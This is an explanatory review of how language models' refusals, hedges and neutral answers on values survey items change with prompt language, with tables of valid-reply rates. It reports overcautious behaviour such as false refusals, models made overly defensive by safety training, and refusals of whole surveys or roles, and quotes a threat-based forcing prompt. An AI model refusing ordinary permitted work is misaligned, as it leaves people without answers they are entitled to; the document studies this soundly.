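# How Refusals and Neutral Answers to Sensitive Value Questions Vary with the Language of the Prompt

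## Value surveys, language models and the kinds of non-answer

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. To find out what values a model expresses, researchers often give it questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people, with items on God, sex, politics or obedience, and compare its answers in different languages. Sometimes the model gives no usable answer, because it declines or only presents both sides. At other times it picks the middle of the scale. How often it responds in these ways can change with the language of the question.

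In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, for example, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) asked five models "Is it ethical to genetically modify humans?" in English and in Norwegian. All five answered the English version. When the question was in Norwegian, content filters blocked the answers of three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4), whether the researchers requested a reply in Norwegian or in English.

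The cause of these non-answers is easy to misjudge. Other results in the same study count against the explanation that the topic is more sensitive in Norwegian. All five models also failed to translate two short, innocuous passages about a heart examination, but only when the prompt was in Norwegian. The three models that gave no answer to the ethics question all ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the other two apparently did not, so the filter may have been Azure's. The researchers also asked each question only once per condition.

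### The World Values Survey

The World Values Survey is one of the questionnaires that researchers borrow most. It began in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered 66 countries and territories. The eighth began in January 2024, and its organisers plan to cover more than 80 countries (World Values Survey, 2025).

The respondents are ordinary adults. According to the World Values Survey's record of the seventh wave, anyone aged 18 or over could take part who had lived in a private household in the country for six months, whatever their citizenship or language. National teams generally aimed for an effective sample of 1,000 to 1,500 people, depending on the size of the country, and mostly interviewed them face to face. Each team also had to translate the English master questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks.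 *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) counts more than 50 such translations. That makes the survey attractive for work on language models: the same item already exists in many languages, with the answers of real people to set beside the model's. (Those answers also feed the cultural map, a chart that places countries on two axes.)

Many items are statements that respondents rate on an agreement scale. The scale for "Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples" has five steps, with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle. Other statements have four steps and no middle, so anyone who answers must lean towards agreeing or disagreeing. For the "justifiability" items, the interviewer names a practice, such as divorce or abortion, and the respondent picks a number from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The following four items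 come from the World Values Survey's master questionnaire for the seventh wave.

| Subject | Item | Scale | Middle option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | How important is God in your life? | 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important) | No single number |
| Sexuality | Homosexuality | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable) | No single number |
| Politics | On the whole, men make better political leaders than women do | Strongly agree, agree, disagree, strongly disagree | None |
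| Authority | Greater respect for authority, as a possible future change | Good, don't mind, bad | Don't mind |

A scale from 1 to 10 has no middle number, because its midpoint is 5.5, so researchers have to decide which answers count as neutral. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025), a chart based on the sexuality item, groups answers 1 to 4 together. This puts a near-neutral 5 on the same side of the cutoff as a 10.

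People also decline to answer. The questionnaire has separate codes for "don't know" and "no answer/refused", but interviewers are not allowed to read either aloud, so respondents have to volunteer these answers.

### How a model learns to answer, and to decline

In the first stage of training, a language model reads a passage, predicts the next word or piece of a word, compares its prediction with the actual text, and slightly adjusts its internal numbers. After a vast number of repetitions, it can continue almost any text fluently. But it does not yet behave like an assistant, and may well follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

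Developers then train the model to imitate good replies to example requests. Some of these examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. In a further stage, human raters compare two replies to the same request, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. A second model can do some of the rating by applying a list of written principles. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model what to decline and how to treat contested subjects.

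The people and texts behind these stages may not represent the world's languages evenly. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a model from Anthropic that was trained mostly on English text. Most of its human feedback came from North Americans, primarily in English, though its written principles encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

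The number of safety examples also matters. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on when models decline to answer, reports an experiment in which a small number of safety examples cut harmful replies without reducing the model's general ability, while too many made it overly defensive. The review also states that a model should decline when asked for its personal opinions or values. By that standard, a model should decline almost every question in a values questionnaire, and a refusal may be what the developers wanted.

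Some refusals come from a separate filter that a service runs on prompts and responses, rather than from the model's training. In the researcher's data, a request blocked by the filter looks much like a refusal by the model.

### Putting the questionnaire to a model

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) describe their procedure in unusual detail in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. They took 39 items from the World Values Survey and 24 from a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, and prepared all 63 in 11 languages. They used official translations where these existed, and first-language speakers corrected machine translations of the rest. They turned each item into a prompt (the text the model receives) containing the question, the answer scale with the meaning of each number, and a request to reply only with "my answer is X".

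The researchers ran each prompt in a separate conversation so that one answer could not influence the next. They repeated every prompt 12 times because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Two of the 12 runs used a setting that nearly removes randomness from the choice of words, and the other ten used one that allows it. Each prompt also had four versions, some with a persona prompt (an instruction to answer as a human being, or as a person from a named country). With ten models, that comes to 63 × 4 × 11 × 10 × 12, or 332,640 replies.

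Even careful translation can change a survey question. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn noticed that the official German version of the item on casual sex refers to frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, while the Arabic version refers to sex outside a formal, marital relationship. A model that answers the English item but declines the Arabic one has, strictly speaking, responded to two different questions.

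It is less clear what the repeated runs represent. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) treats each session as comparable to one human respondent, on the theory that a model contains something like many different speakers and each session draws one of them. This conveniently lets researchers treat the replies much like a national sample, but it is a large assumption, because a thousand sessions with one model all come from the same training.

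*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) applies the same basic design to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey and 13 language-country pairs.

### Refusals, hedges and neutral answers

Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for any refusal to answer, on a spectrum from partial to full. A partial abstention might include a statement that the model cannot answer, followed by a guess at the answer. They list five ways a model can express abstention: it may state that it cannot help, dispute the question, present several perspectives without a preference, answer cautiously with a disclaimer because of a perceived risk, or decline to be concrete because it lacks knowledge or certainty.

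Survey work needs a coarser division. In a *refusal*, the model declines to give an opinion or choose an option, for any reason. In a *hedge*, it sets out several views or adds caveats without committing to an answer. If the model adds a caveat and then picks "agree", the researcher can still record "agree".

Wen and colleagues leave out replies that ignore or reframe the question, which they class as failures to follow instructions. The distinction hardly matters when scoring a survey, because these replies cannot be placed on the scale either. The wider term *non-answer* therefore covers refusals, uncommitted hedges, and replies that are off-topic or unreadable. A *neutral answer* is the choice of a middle option on the scale, such as "neither agree nor disagree", so it is not a non-answer. The *valid reply rate* is the share of replies that the researcher can read as a point on the scale.

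The following invented replies illustrate the differences. They answer the item about homosexual couples as parents, which is scored from 1 ("agree strongly") to 5 ("disagree strongly").

| Kind of reply | Invented example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Firm answer | "Agree." | 2 |
| Neutral answer | "Neither agree nor disagree." | 3 |
| Refusal | "As an AI I hold no opinion on this, so I won't choose an option." | None |
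| Hedge | "Some people point to how well the children do, others to their religious beliefs. Both deserve a hearing." | None |
| Off-topic reply | "Adoption laws vary from country to country. Here is an overview." | None |

Two of the five replies have a score, so the valid reply rate is 40% and the average score is 2.5. If a researcher treats the three evasive replies as roughly neutral and scores each one as 3, the average rises to 2.8 and the valid reply rate appears to be 100%. This makes the model look more hesitant about gay parents, even though its replies are the same.

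The replies also call for different explanations. "Neither agree nor disagree" is a mild position that many human respondents also take. The refusal does not show what the model would have chosen if pressed. The overview of adoption law might result from the model's poor understanding of the language rather than from its safety training.

Some replies are hard to classify. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, its reply gave the listed option "Depends on the situation", followed by an explanation that, as an AI system, it makes no moral judgments. The reply is formally valid because it picks a listed option, but in substance it is close to a refusal.

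It can also be unclear what a model has refused. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 turned down an entire survey of political claims with the words "I'm not going to complete this survey in the format requested", objecting to the format as well as the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when told to answer as a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes, rejected the role in all 173 recorded attempts. It answered all eighteen items under three other identities, so counting refusals by item would have wrongly marked even the statement that the world is pretty safe as sensitive.

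### What a change of language can reveal

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn point out that researchers vary the prompt language for one of two reasons. Some want to know whether a model is consistent, meaning that it answers a question the same way in every language. Others want to know whether its answers match those of each language's speakers, for example whether its answers in Turkish resemble those of people in Turkey.

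Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, set out two competing hypotheses on the first question. A model may behave like a polyglot, one person who holds the same opinions in every language, or like a multitude of monolingual models with different values that share a single program. In their example of a multitude, the model agrees in English that work is a duty towards society but disagrees in German.

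The two aims can conflict, because a model cannot match both Germans and Americans where they differ and still be perfectly consistent. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn decline to say whether matching each population or being consistent would be better.

Non-answers cause problems both when researchers compare a model's answers across languages and when they compare those answers with the views of each language's speakers. A model that answers a question in English but refuses it in Arabic is inconsistent, but comparing average scores cannot reveal this. A refusal also leaves researchers with nothing to compare with the national figures, so the result depends on whichever items the model answered in that language.

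GlobalOpinionQA was an early multilingual attempt at the second question. Durmus and colleagues assembled its 2,556 items from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. When they put the items to their model in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, its answers did not move towards those of people who speak these languages. Even in Russian, they stayed closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion. The researchers scored the probabilities the model assigned to the listed options, a form of forced choice, so the comparison could not include refusals in the model's own words.

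## How question format and answer coding create or hide non-answers

Suppose a model tends to refuse the item "Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples" in Turkish but answers it in English. Whether this difference appears in the data depends on how the researcher runs the survey. The prompt may press the model to choose an answer or let it reason first. The researcher may use the written reply or only the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, and may ask again after a refusal. The researcher also needs a rule for converting text into a number. Each of these choices can hide the Turkish refusal or record it as a score, and can also turn a usable answer into a non-answer.

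### Telling the model to choose

A survey prompt can just list the options, or it can make the question a forced choice by adding a sentence such as "You have to pick one of the four options". Early research on the political views of language models relied heavily on such sentences. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that had used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements. The test offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the 12 studies used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four.

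In January 2024 the researchers gave the test to ten models, first without forcing an answer and then with four different instructions meant to force one. These ranged in severity from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the person asking would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die.

| Model | Valid answers without forcing | What forcing did |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid with every wording |
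| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 71.0% | Worked best in its mildest form |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.2% | Plain instructions worked, threats backfired |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.5% | Plain instructions worked, threats backfired |
| GPT-3.5, two versions | 0 and 1 of 62 | At least 80.6% valid |
| Zephyr 7B | 0% | Worked best in its mildest form |
| GPT-4, two versions | 0% | Few or no valid answers with any wording |

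Two of the researchers then labelled 100 of the invalid replies from the unforced runs by hand. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides, but it refused outright to answer in only 6. In 22 replies it argued for one side without naming an option. A coder looking for the direction of the argument could probably have scored some of those 22, so a few of the non-answers resulted from the coding rule rather than from the model declining to take a side.

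These models are now old, and current ones mostly answer, at least in English. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 53 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, 20 times each. The prompt asked for a whole number on the scale and applied no further pressure. Refusal rates ran from 0.8% for a large Mistral model to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, with GPT-5.5 at 4.6%. The comparison with 2024 is loose, because 21 of the questions only ask how much the respondent resembles a fictional person, which is much easier to answer than whether one agrees with a statement about abortion.

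The subject also affects how much the wording matters. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studies unnecessary refusals by models playing personas, which themselves change how often a model replies. It reports that models refused more when the prompt did not force an answer. On a task about offensive language, Llama 3 8B refused 54.6% of unforced prompts and Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7%. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the strictness of the prompt made little or no difference.

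Translating an instruction changes its wording, and even a small change in wording can change a model's answer. In experiments by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Across ten such paraphrases, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14. Translation usually changes a sentence more than these paraphrases do, so a gap between English and Turkish answers could come from phrasing alone. A researcher who uses only one wording per language cannot tell whether it does.

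The other is that many models follow instructions less reliably outside English. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested six models built for India and six global ones. One version of the prompt had both the question and the formatting instructions in Hindi, but the paper left it out of its cultural map because most of the models followed the instructions poorly. The map instead uses a version with the question in Hindi and the instructions in English. This was a sensible change, but it means the map shows how the models respond to a mixed-language prompt that few Hindi speakers would write. The excluded version also shows how a model can fail to choose an option in Hindi without being more cautious about the subject.

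A stricter kind of forced choice uses software to block every output except the listed options, rather than relying on the model to follow instructions. The model then cannot refuse, even if it otherwise would have. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a survey answer out of a model, including this one, using 32 million simulated answers from ten models. The restricted formats matched human survey data best overall.

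That result needs some care. The models had to predict the answers of particular people in the United States and Germany, mostly how they had voted, so it does not follow that restriction brings out a model's own leanings. Ahnert and colleagues count invalid replies without separating refusals from other failures. Nor can they isolate the effect of language, since the German prompts always went with German surveys and the English prompts with American ones. (In the appendix, the German prompt for some of the methods even ends with an English sentence, the one telling the model to respond only with an answer option.)

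### Rewording, dropping and reasoning first

Some researchers try to prevent refusals by choosing and rewording their questions in advance. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Jindřich Libovický took items from the World Values Survey and left out those about income, health and personal experience, which he expected models to reject. He made others less personal, for example by changing "your life" to "human life". He also removed items that did not exist in every language version, which left 143 items in English, German and Czech.

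The precaution is reasonable, because a model has no income to report. But it rests on a guess about what models reject, and the study does not report how often they did so in any of the three languages. The rewording also turns a question about a person's own priorities, how important family is "in your life", into something closer to a general judgement about its importance "in human life".

Libovický then compared two types of prompt. The direct prompt told the model to say a number "and nothing else", while the step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompt asked for a justification first and the number at the end. He converted every scale to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences between the model's answers and a country's average answers, so a lower figure means a closer match. For comparison, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009 on this measure, and Germany and Iran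 by 0.069.

For the Mistral model in English, reasoning first brought the distance from American respondents down from 0.041 to 0.022. For EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, the effect depended on the language:

| Prompt language and comparison group | Number only | Justification first |
|---|---|---|
| English, American respondents | 0.059 | 0.125 |
| German, German respondents | 0.121 | 0.179 |
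| Czech, Czech respondents | 0.129 | 0.119 |

With direct answers, EuroLLM's responses in English are much closer to Americans' than its responses in Czech are to Czechs', but with reasoning the two distances are about equal. A second measure in the study, which compares the whole spread of answers rather than only the average, changes in the same directions. These figures come from runs that sampled words with some randomness. When Mistral's output always used the most likely next word, its distance in English with reasoning was 0.188 instead of 0.022, so the method of generating text can matter more than the prompt.

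None of this shows whether reasoning makes refusals rarer, and there are arguments both ways. Asking only for a number should suppress hedges because it leaves no room for a disclaimer, while a model that first writes out the case for and against gay parents may then pick the middle option or decline to choose. But writing a justification first also lets a cautious model state its caveats before it gives a number.

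Limits on reply length can also create non-answers. Researchers usually cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a reply, and a sentence often takes more tokens in a language that was rare in the training data. In the English-Norwegian comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, a noticeable share of replies broke off mid-sentence, and these were concentrated among the Norwegian replies. In a step-by-step format the score comes last, so a reply that is cut off loses its score. It would then look like a non-answer, even though the model was working toward a score.

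Token counts are a poor explanation for refusals themselves. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studied requests to rewrite hateful text in a harmless form, which models sometimes wrongly refuse. In Spanish, Chinese, French, German and Korean, the texts that models refused had about as many tokens as the rest. Spanish had substantially more wrong refusals, and length did not explain them.

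### Reading probabilities instead of the reply

A researcher can also get an answer without having the model write a reply. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the options are labelled A, B and C, the researcher can compare only the probabilities of those three letters and take the most probable one as the answer. This method takes little compute and always gives a result.

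The trouble is in "ignore everything else". Say that after the Turkish version of an item, 90% of the probability goes to a word that opens a refusal, 6% to A, 3% to B and 1% to C. To get a distribution over the options, the researcher divides each option's probability by their total:

P(A) = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01) = 0.60

B gets 0.30 and C gets 0.10. In English, the model might put 60%, 30% and 10% directly on A, B and C and never refuse. The two languages would then produce identical data, even though a Turkish user would almost always get a refusal and an English user never would.

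*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) measured how often a model's most probable option letter differs from its written answer, using 414 questions from American opinion polls and six models, with the options shuffled ten times. The two disagreed in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B, and the rate fell with model size, to 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals, which made up as much as 51.4% of the 7B model's written replies, caused a good part of the disagreement, but a considerable part had nothing to do with safety. When the prompt included a sample answer that happened to be "C", C was the most probable letter for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

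Wang and colleagues found an even clearer case in a general knowledge test. Llama 2 7B's written responses refused every question in a section on moral scenarios, so it scored zero there. The probabilities it assigned to the answer letters still gave an answer to each question.

A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more stable than first-token answers when the researchers altered the prompt. The two were about equally stable only for a Mistral model, the one case in which the first token matched the text. Ahnert and colleagues later advised against using token probabilities for simulated surveys. In their data, token-probability methods also produced more invalid results, especially with models that write out their reasoning before answering.

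The method is still used, partly because it seems to solve the problem of refusals. Agarwal and colleagues used it for 94 opinion questions and called that part of their study "safe from refusal". It let them keep the all-Hindi prompts that they had dropped from the map. The method makes the data complete but removes the evidence of refusal. In one of their examples, which asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, "Refused" was among the options. In India, 19% of human respondents fell into that category, but the two models in the example, one global and one Indian, gave it less than 1%. Models usually refuse by writing a sentence, which the method does not examine, and seldom by picking the "Refused" option.

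Reading a model's answer from its first token works only if each option starts with a different token, which depends on the language. "Agree" and "disagree" start with different tokens, but the German equivalents, "stimme zu" and "stimme nicht zu", begin with the same word, so the first token cannot separate them. Labelling the options with letters or numbers avoids this, but only if the model tends to begin its answer with the label in every language. A longer polite opening in one language is enough to break the method.

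### Asking again

When a model refuses to answer, the researcher can repeat the question. For their cultural map, Agarwal and colleagues asked each model ten questions from the World Values Survey, 100 times each. Some models refused, especially on subjects such as abortion. The researchers therefore added an instruction against refusing, allowed a little randomness in the model's wording, and tried up to ten times to get a valid answer before counting a reply as invalid.

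Ten attempts are a lot. If a model gives a valid answer with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one valid answer in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model answers 90% of the time in English and 20% of the time in Arabic. If it gets up to ten attempts at each question, its valid reply rates rise to practically 100% and 89%, and the gap shrinks from 70 percentage points to 11. Even a model that answers only 5% of the time would give a valid answer in 40% of cases. The Arabic scores then come from the attempts in which the model happened not to refuse, which may not be typical.

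Repeating a question can have this effect even when nobody intends it as a retry. Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times and used the most common answer. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 20.8% of the time, but it gave at least one answer to 48 of the 53 questions, or 90.6%. On its own, the 90.6% figure would make the model seem less reluctant than it was.

Retries would do little harm if researchers also reported the results of the first attempts. Researchers comparing languages could calculate scores from the data after retries and refusal rates from the first attempts alone. This would require no extra queries, because the first attempts are made anyway.

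Instead of asking again, some studies drop the question. Wightman and colleagues excluded eight questions that at least one model never answered, so that they could compare all ten models on the same set. Most of the eight were about controversial subjects or specific institutions, and four were also among the questions that human respondents most often left unanswered. Nguyen and colleagues dropped a question for a given model if any of its four combinations of prompt and reply language was missing. This removed only 3 of 340 cases. But under this rule a block in Norwegian also removes the English answer, so the analysis loses the cases that differ most clearly between languages.

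### Turning text into a score

The simplest way to code free-form replies is to match them against a list of phrases. Röttger and colleagues counted a multiple-choice reply as valid if it named exactly one option, and invalid if it began with words such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Such a list needs a careful equivalent in every language. A program that looks for the digits 1 to 5 may also miss an Arabic reply that uses Eastern Arabic numerals, and record a clear "4" as a non-answer.

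Such tools vary widely in accuracy, even within English. Phrase matching correctly classified 55% of the opinion poll replies that Wang and colleagues studied. A general-purpose Mistral model classified 35% correctly when given no examples, and 99% after training on 1,000 replies labelled by people. Wightman and colleagues' rules correctly classified 97.6% of 127 difficult replies, so simple rules can be enough when the replies are short and the prompt asks for a number.

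For longer texts, researchers now often use a second model as a judge. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether short English opinion pieces agreed with a statement, disagreed or did neither, and its labels matched human ones in 99% to 100% of cases. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judge models the same content in 25 languages. Agreement across languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It was worst in languages with little training data, and neither a larger model nor multilingual training directly improved it. A review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), lists a study in which the judge's agreement with humans was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

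These results come from a variety of tasks, and spotting a refusal is probably easier than grading an essay. But even small errors can distort a comparison between languages if they are concentrated in one of them. If a model refuses 30% of items in both English and Bengali, and the judge mistakes a third of the Bengali refusals for answers, the published refusal rates will be 30% for English and 20% for Bengali, and the model will seem more willing to answer in Bengali.

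Checking replies by hand in each language guards against this. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested whether models refuse more when the prompt mentions a supreme court. For the model Apertus, the effect was strong in French and much weaker in German. The researchers suspected that their keyword list and judge model had missed German refusals, so they read the German replies that had been counted as compliance. The model had in fact complied, so the difference between the languages was real.

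The labels available to the judge also affect how non-answers are recorded. Röttger and colleagues included "neither", which keeps non-answers visible but puts refusals and balanced essays in the same category. In the open-ended methods of Ahnert and colleagues, a model first writes freely and then classifies its own text, but the software allows only the survey's options as labels, so even a text that commits to nothing is recorded as a choice. On a five-point scale, a judge may well score a balanced essay as 3, which turns a hedge into a neutral answer. This has the same effect as midpoint imputation (replacing a missing answer with the middle of the scale), but it happens without anyone choosing it.

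### Is forced choice worth it?

The main argument for forced choice is that it gives every model a score on the same items in every language. Some methods need this. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, could not leave out abortion, because a place on the cultural map depends on ten particular items. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the Political Compass Test, acknowledges that fixed options lose much of what a model might say, but defends them as a consistent and manageable basis for large-scale comparison. It adds that earlier work found models leaning the same way across many questionnaires. Human surveys also press people to choose, since interviewers do not read out "don't know" as an option.

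Röttger and colleagues object that a side taken only under pressure is weak evidence about the model, and that people seldom give chatbots multiple-choice surveys. To get closer to ordinary use, they asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts on the same 62 statements. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in the written pieces, while neither model shifted from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

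Both formats in this comparison were forced, because the writing prompts also told the model to take a clear stance. Only the kind of task changed, so the finding does not quite support the case against forced choice, for which it is often cited. The high rate of non-answers in the unforced runs is better evidence, but it is dated. If a model answers 95% of items without pressure, forcing the remaining 5% does little harm, though the objection still holds for a model that refuses a fifth of them.

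Researchers also have no agreed way to correct scores for the effect of forcing models to choose from fixed options. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites conflicting earlier findings. In one study, models' choices became closer to random after researchers adjusted for the order and labels of the options. In another, models' answers matched particular cultures more closely when the fixed options were removed. A third found that models answered fairly consistently with and without fixed options.

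If a model declines an item in Turkish but answers it in English, forced choice removes that difference between the languages from the results. A forced score can still estimate which way the model leans when it has to choose, but it needs to be reported alongside an unforced run of the same items, with the valid reply rate for each language before any retries or exclusions.

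## Refusal rates by language on general value questionnaires

Few researchers publish valid reply rates for each prompt language. The fullest set comes from *LLMs and Cultural Values*, an 11-language study by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn. They ran the experiments between November 2024 and April 2025, and the journal version came out in July 2026. By then the models they tested were old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model from Alibaba.

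A program coded any reply that contained a single number on the scale, and people read the rest. They accepted numbers spelled out in words or written in another script, so a reply in Arabic-script numerals still counted as an answer. They also coded a range such as "between 5 and 7" as its midpoint. Of the replies, 93.5% were valid.

### Valid replies in 11 languages

Each item came in four versions. One had no persona prompt. Another asked the model, in the local language, to reply from the perspective of a human. The other two asked it to reply from the perspective of a person from a particular country, one in the language paired with that country (for example, an Iranian in Farsi) and the other in English.

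The table gives the share of valid replies without a persona and with the human persona. The last column averages the study's human-persona figures for the seven non-OpenAI models.

| Prompt language | No persona | Human persona | Human persona, without the GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 91.2% | 96.9% | 99.6% |
| English | 89.9% | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| Arabic | 92.4% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| Hindi | 91.2% | 94.4% | 97.8% |
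| Dutch | 89.9% | 94.0% | 99.5% |
| Turkish | 88.0% | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| German | 87.8% | 92.2% | 97.9% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 88.4% | 90.7% | 99.9% |
| Chinese | 89.4% | 89.4% | 98.4% |
| Farsi | 90.8% | 88.9% | 97.7% |
| Russian | 87.9% | 88.4% | 99.3% |

With the human persona, the valid reply rates in Japanese and Russian differ by 8.4 percentage points. Most of that gap comes from the three GPT models. Without them, the Russian rate rises to 99.3% and the range across languages shrinks to about two points. The middle column is therefore not a reliable ranking of how cautious language models in general are in each language.

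Individual models differ far more across languages than the averages suggest. These are again the figures for the human persona:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.5% (Farsi) | 92.3% (Japanese) | 90.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.6% (Russian) | 100% (Hindi) | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% (Farsi) | 99.8% (English) | 99.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% (Hindi) | 100% (five languages) | 100% |
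| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 91.8% (German) | 100% (eight languages) | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 93.9% (Turkish) | 100% (English) | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.5% (German) | 99.7% (Russian) | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.2% (Turkish) | 100% (all others) | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Qwen gave a valid answer every time, with or without a persona. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to every item in Hindi but to little more than a third in Russian, while GPT-4 had a higher valid reply rate in Russian (78.0%) than in Hindi (63.5%). Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate dropped noticeably only in German, a language with plenty of training text. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn say there is no easy explanation for the differences between languages, and conclude that the model and the item affect the valid reply rate more than the language does.

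For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a difference of four to seven points between languages may be noise. The local language for the United States is English, so by the study's description the two versions with an American persona are the same prompt. Yet GPT-3.5 gave 74.2% valid replies to one and 67.1% to the other, and GPT-4 gave 90.4% and 94.7%. GPT-4's gap of 56 points between Farsi and Japanese is far too large to dismiss as noise of this kind.

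### What persona prompts change

On average, the models answered more often when the persona was more specific. The valid reply rate was 89.7% with no persona, 92.7% with the human persona, 95.0% with a national persona in the local language and 96.6% with a national persona in English.

Some of the first increase may come from a sentence that opened every persona prompt but was missing from the prompt with no persona. The sentence stated that the user already knew the model was an AI without preferences and did not want to hear this again. It is hard to know whether the models answered more often because of this sentence or because they had a role to play.

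The effect of the human persona also varied by language. It raised the valid reply rate by about six points in English, Japanese and Turkish, left it unchanged in Chinese and lowered it by about two points in Farsi. As a result, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest rates grew from 4.6 points to 8.4. Adding a persona to get more complete data can therefore increase the difference between languages.

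GPT-3.5's overall response rate fell from 85.7% with no persona to 70.6% with a human persona, and its rate in Chinese fell from 86.8% to 42.3%. Some of its refusals were about the role rather than the question, such as a reply that it could not pretend to be a Brazilian person. Mistral Large's response rate in Turkish rose from 61.0% to 93.9% with the human persona.

The national personas allow a cleaner test of language because the same request exists in English and in the local language. Asked to answer as an Iranian, GPT-4 gave valid replies to 53.0% of the prompts in Farsi and 96.9% of those in English. Across all ten models, 90.7% of replies with the Russian persona were valid in Russian and 97.6% in English. English had the higher rate for seven of the ten countries where another language was available. The exceptions were the Arab countries, India and Japan, but without GPT-3.5, English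 had the higher rate for all ten. As an Indian, GPT-3.5 answered 99.7% of the prompts in Hindi and only 61.6% in English.

In this study, a model was usually more likely to answer on behalf of an Iranian or a Russian when prompted in English than in that person's own language. This is evidence against the idea that the models were mainly avoiding the countries or their people.

The details of a persona can also provoke refusals. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models play women with different demographic profiles and answer a survey about abortion. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, and it did so for between 8.3% and 10.2% of its 627 personas in each of three runs. The share of personas refused in at least one run was 8.1% for white personas and 75.0% for those whose race was listed as "Other". The refusal messages cited the topic, answer options that might stigmatise women who had had abortions,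 or the involvement of a minor.

### Which items go unanswered

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn report in their main text that the item on pride in one's country had the fewest valid replies, followed by the item on abortion. In their appendix, which excludes the prompts with no persona, abortion had the fewest. The following figures are from the appendix.

| Item | Human persona, local languages | National persona, English | Average of the three persona versions |
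|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 76.4% | 91.5% | 84.7% |
| Suicide | 77.5% | 93.3% | 85.9% |
| Pride in one's country | 78.9% | 96.1% | 86.2% |
| Importance of religion | 80.2% | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Homosexuality | 84.8% | 91.8% | 87.4% |
| One's own state of health | 83.6% | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Private or state ownership of business | 83.6% | 92.2% | 88.5% |
| Prostitution | 85.7% | 94.2% | 89.7% |
| Parents beating children | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
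| Subordinates afraid to contradict their boss | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

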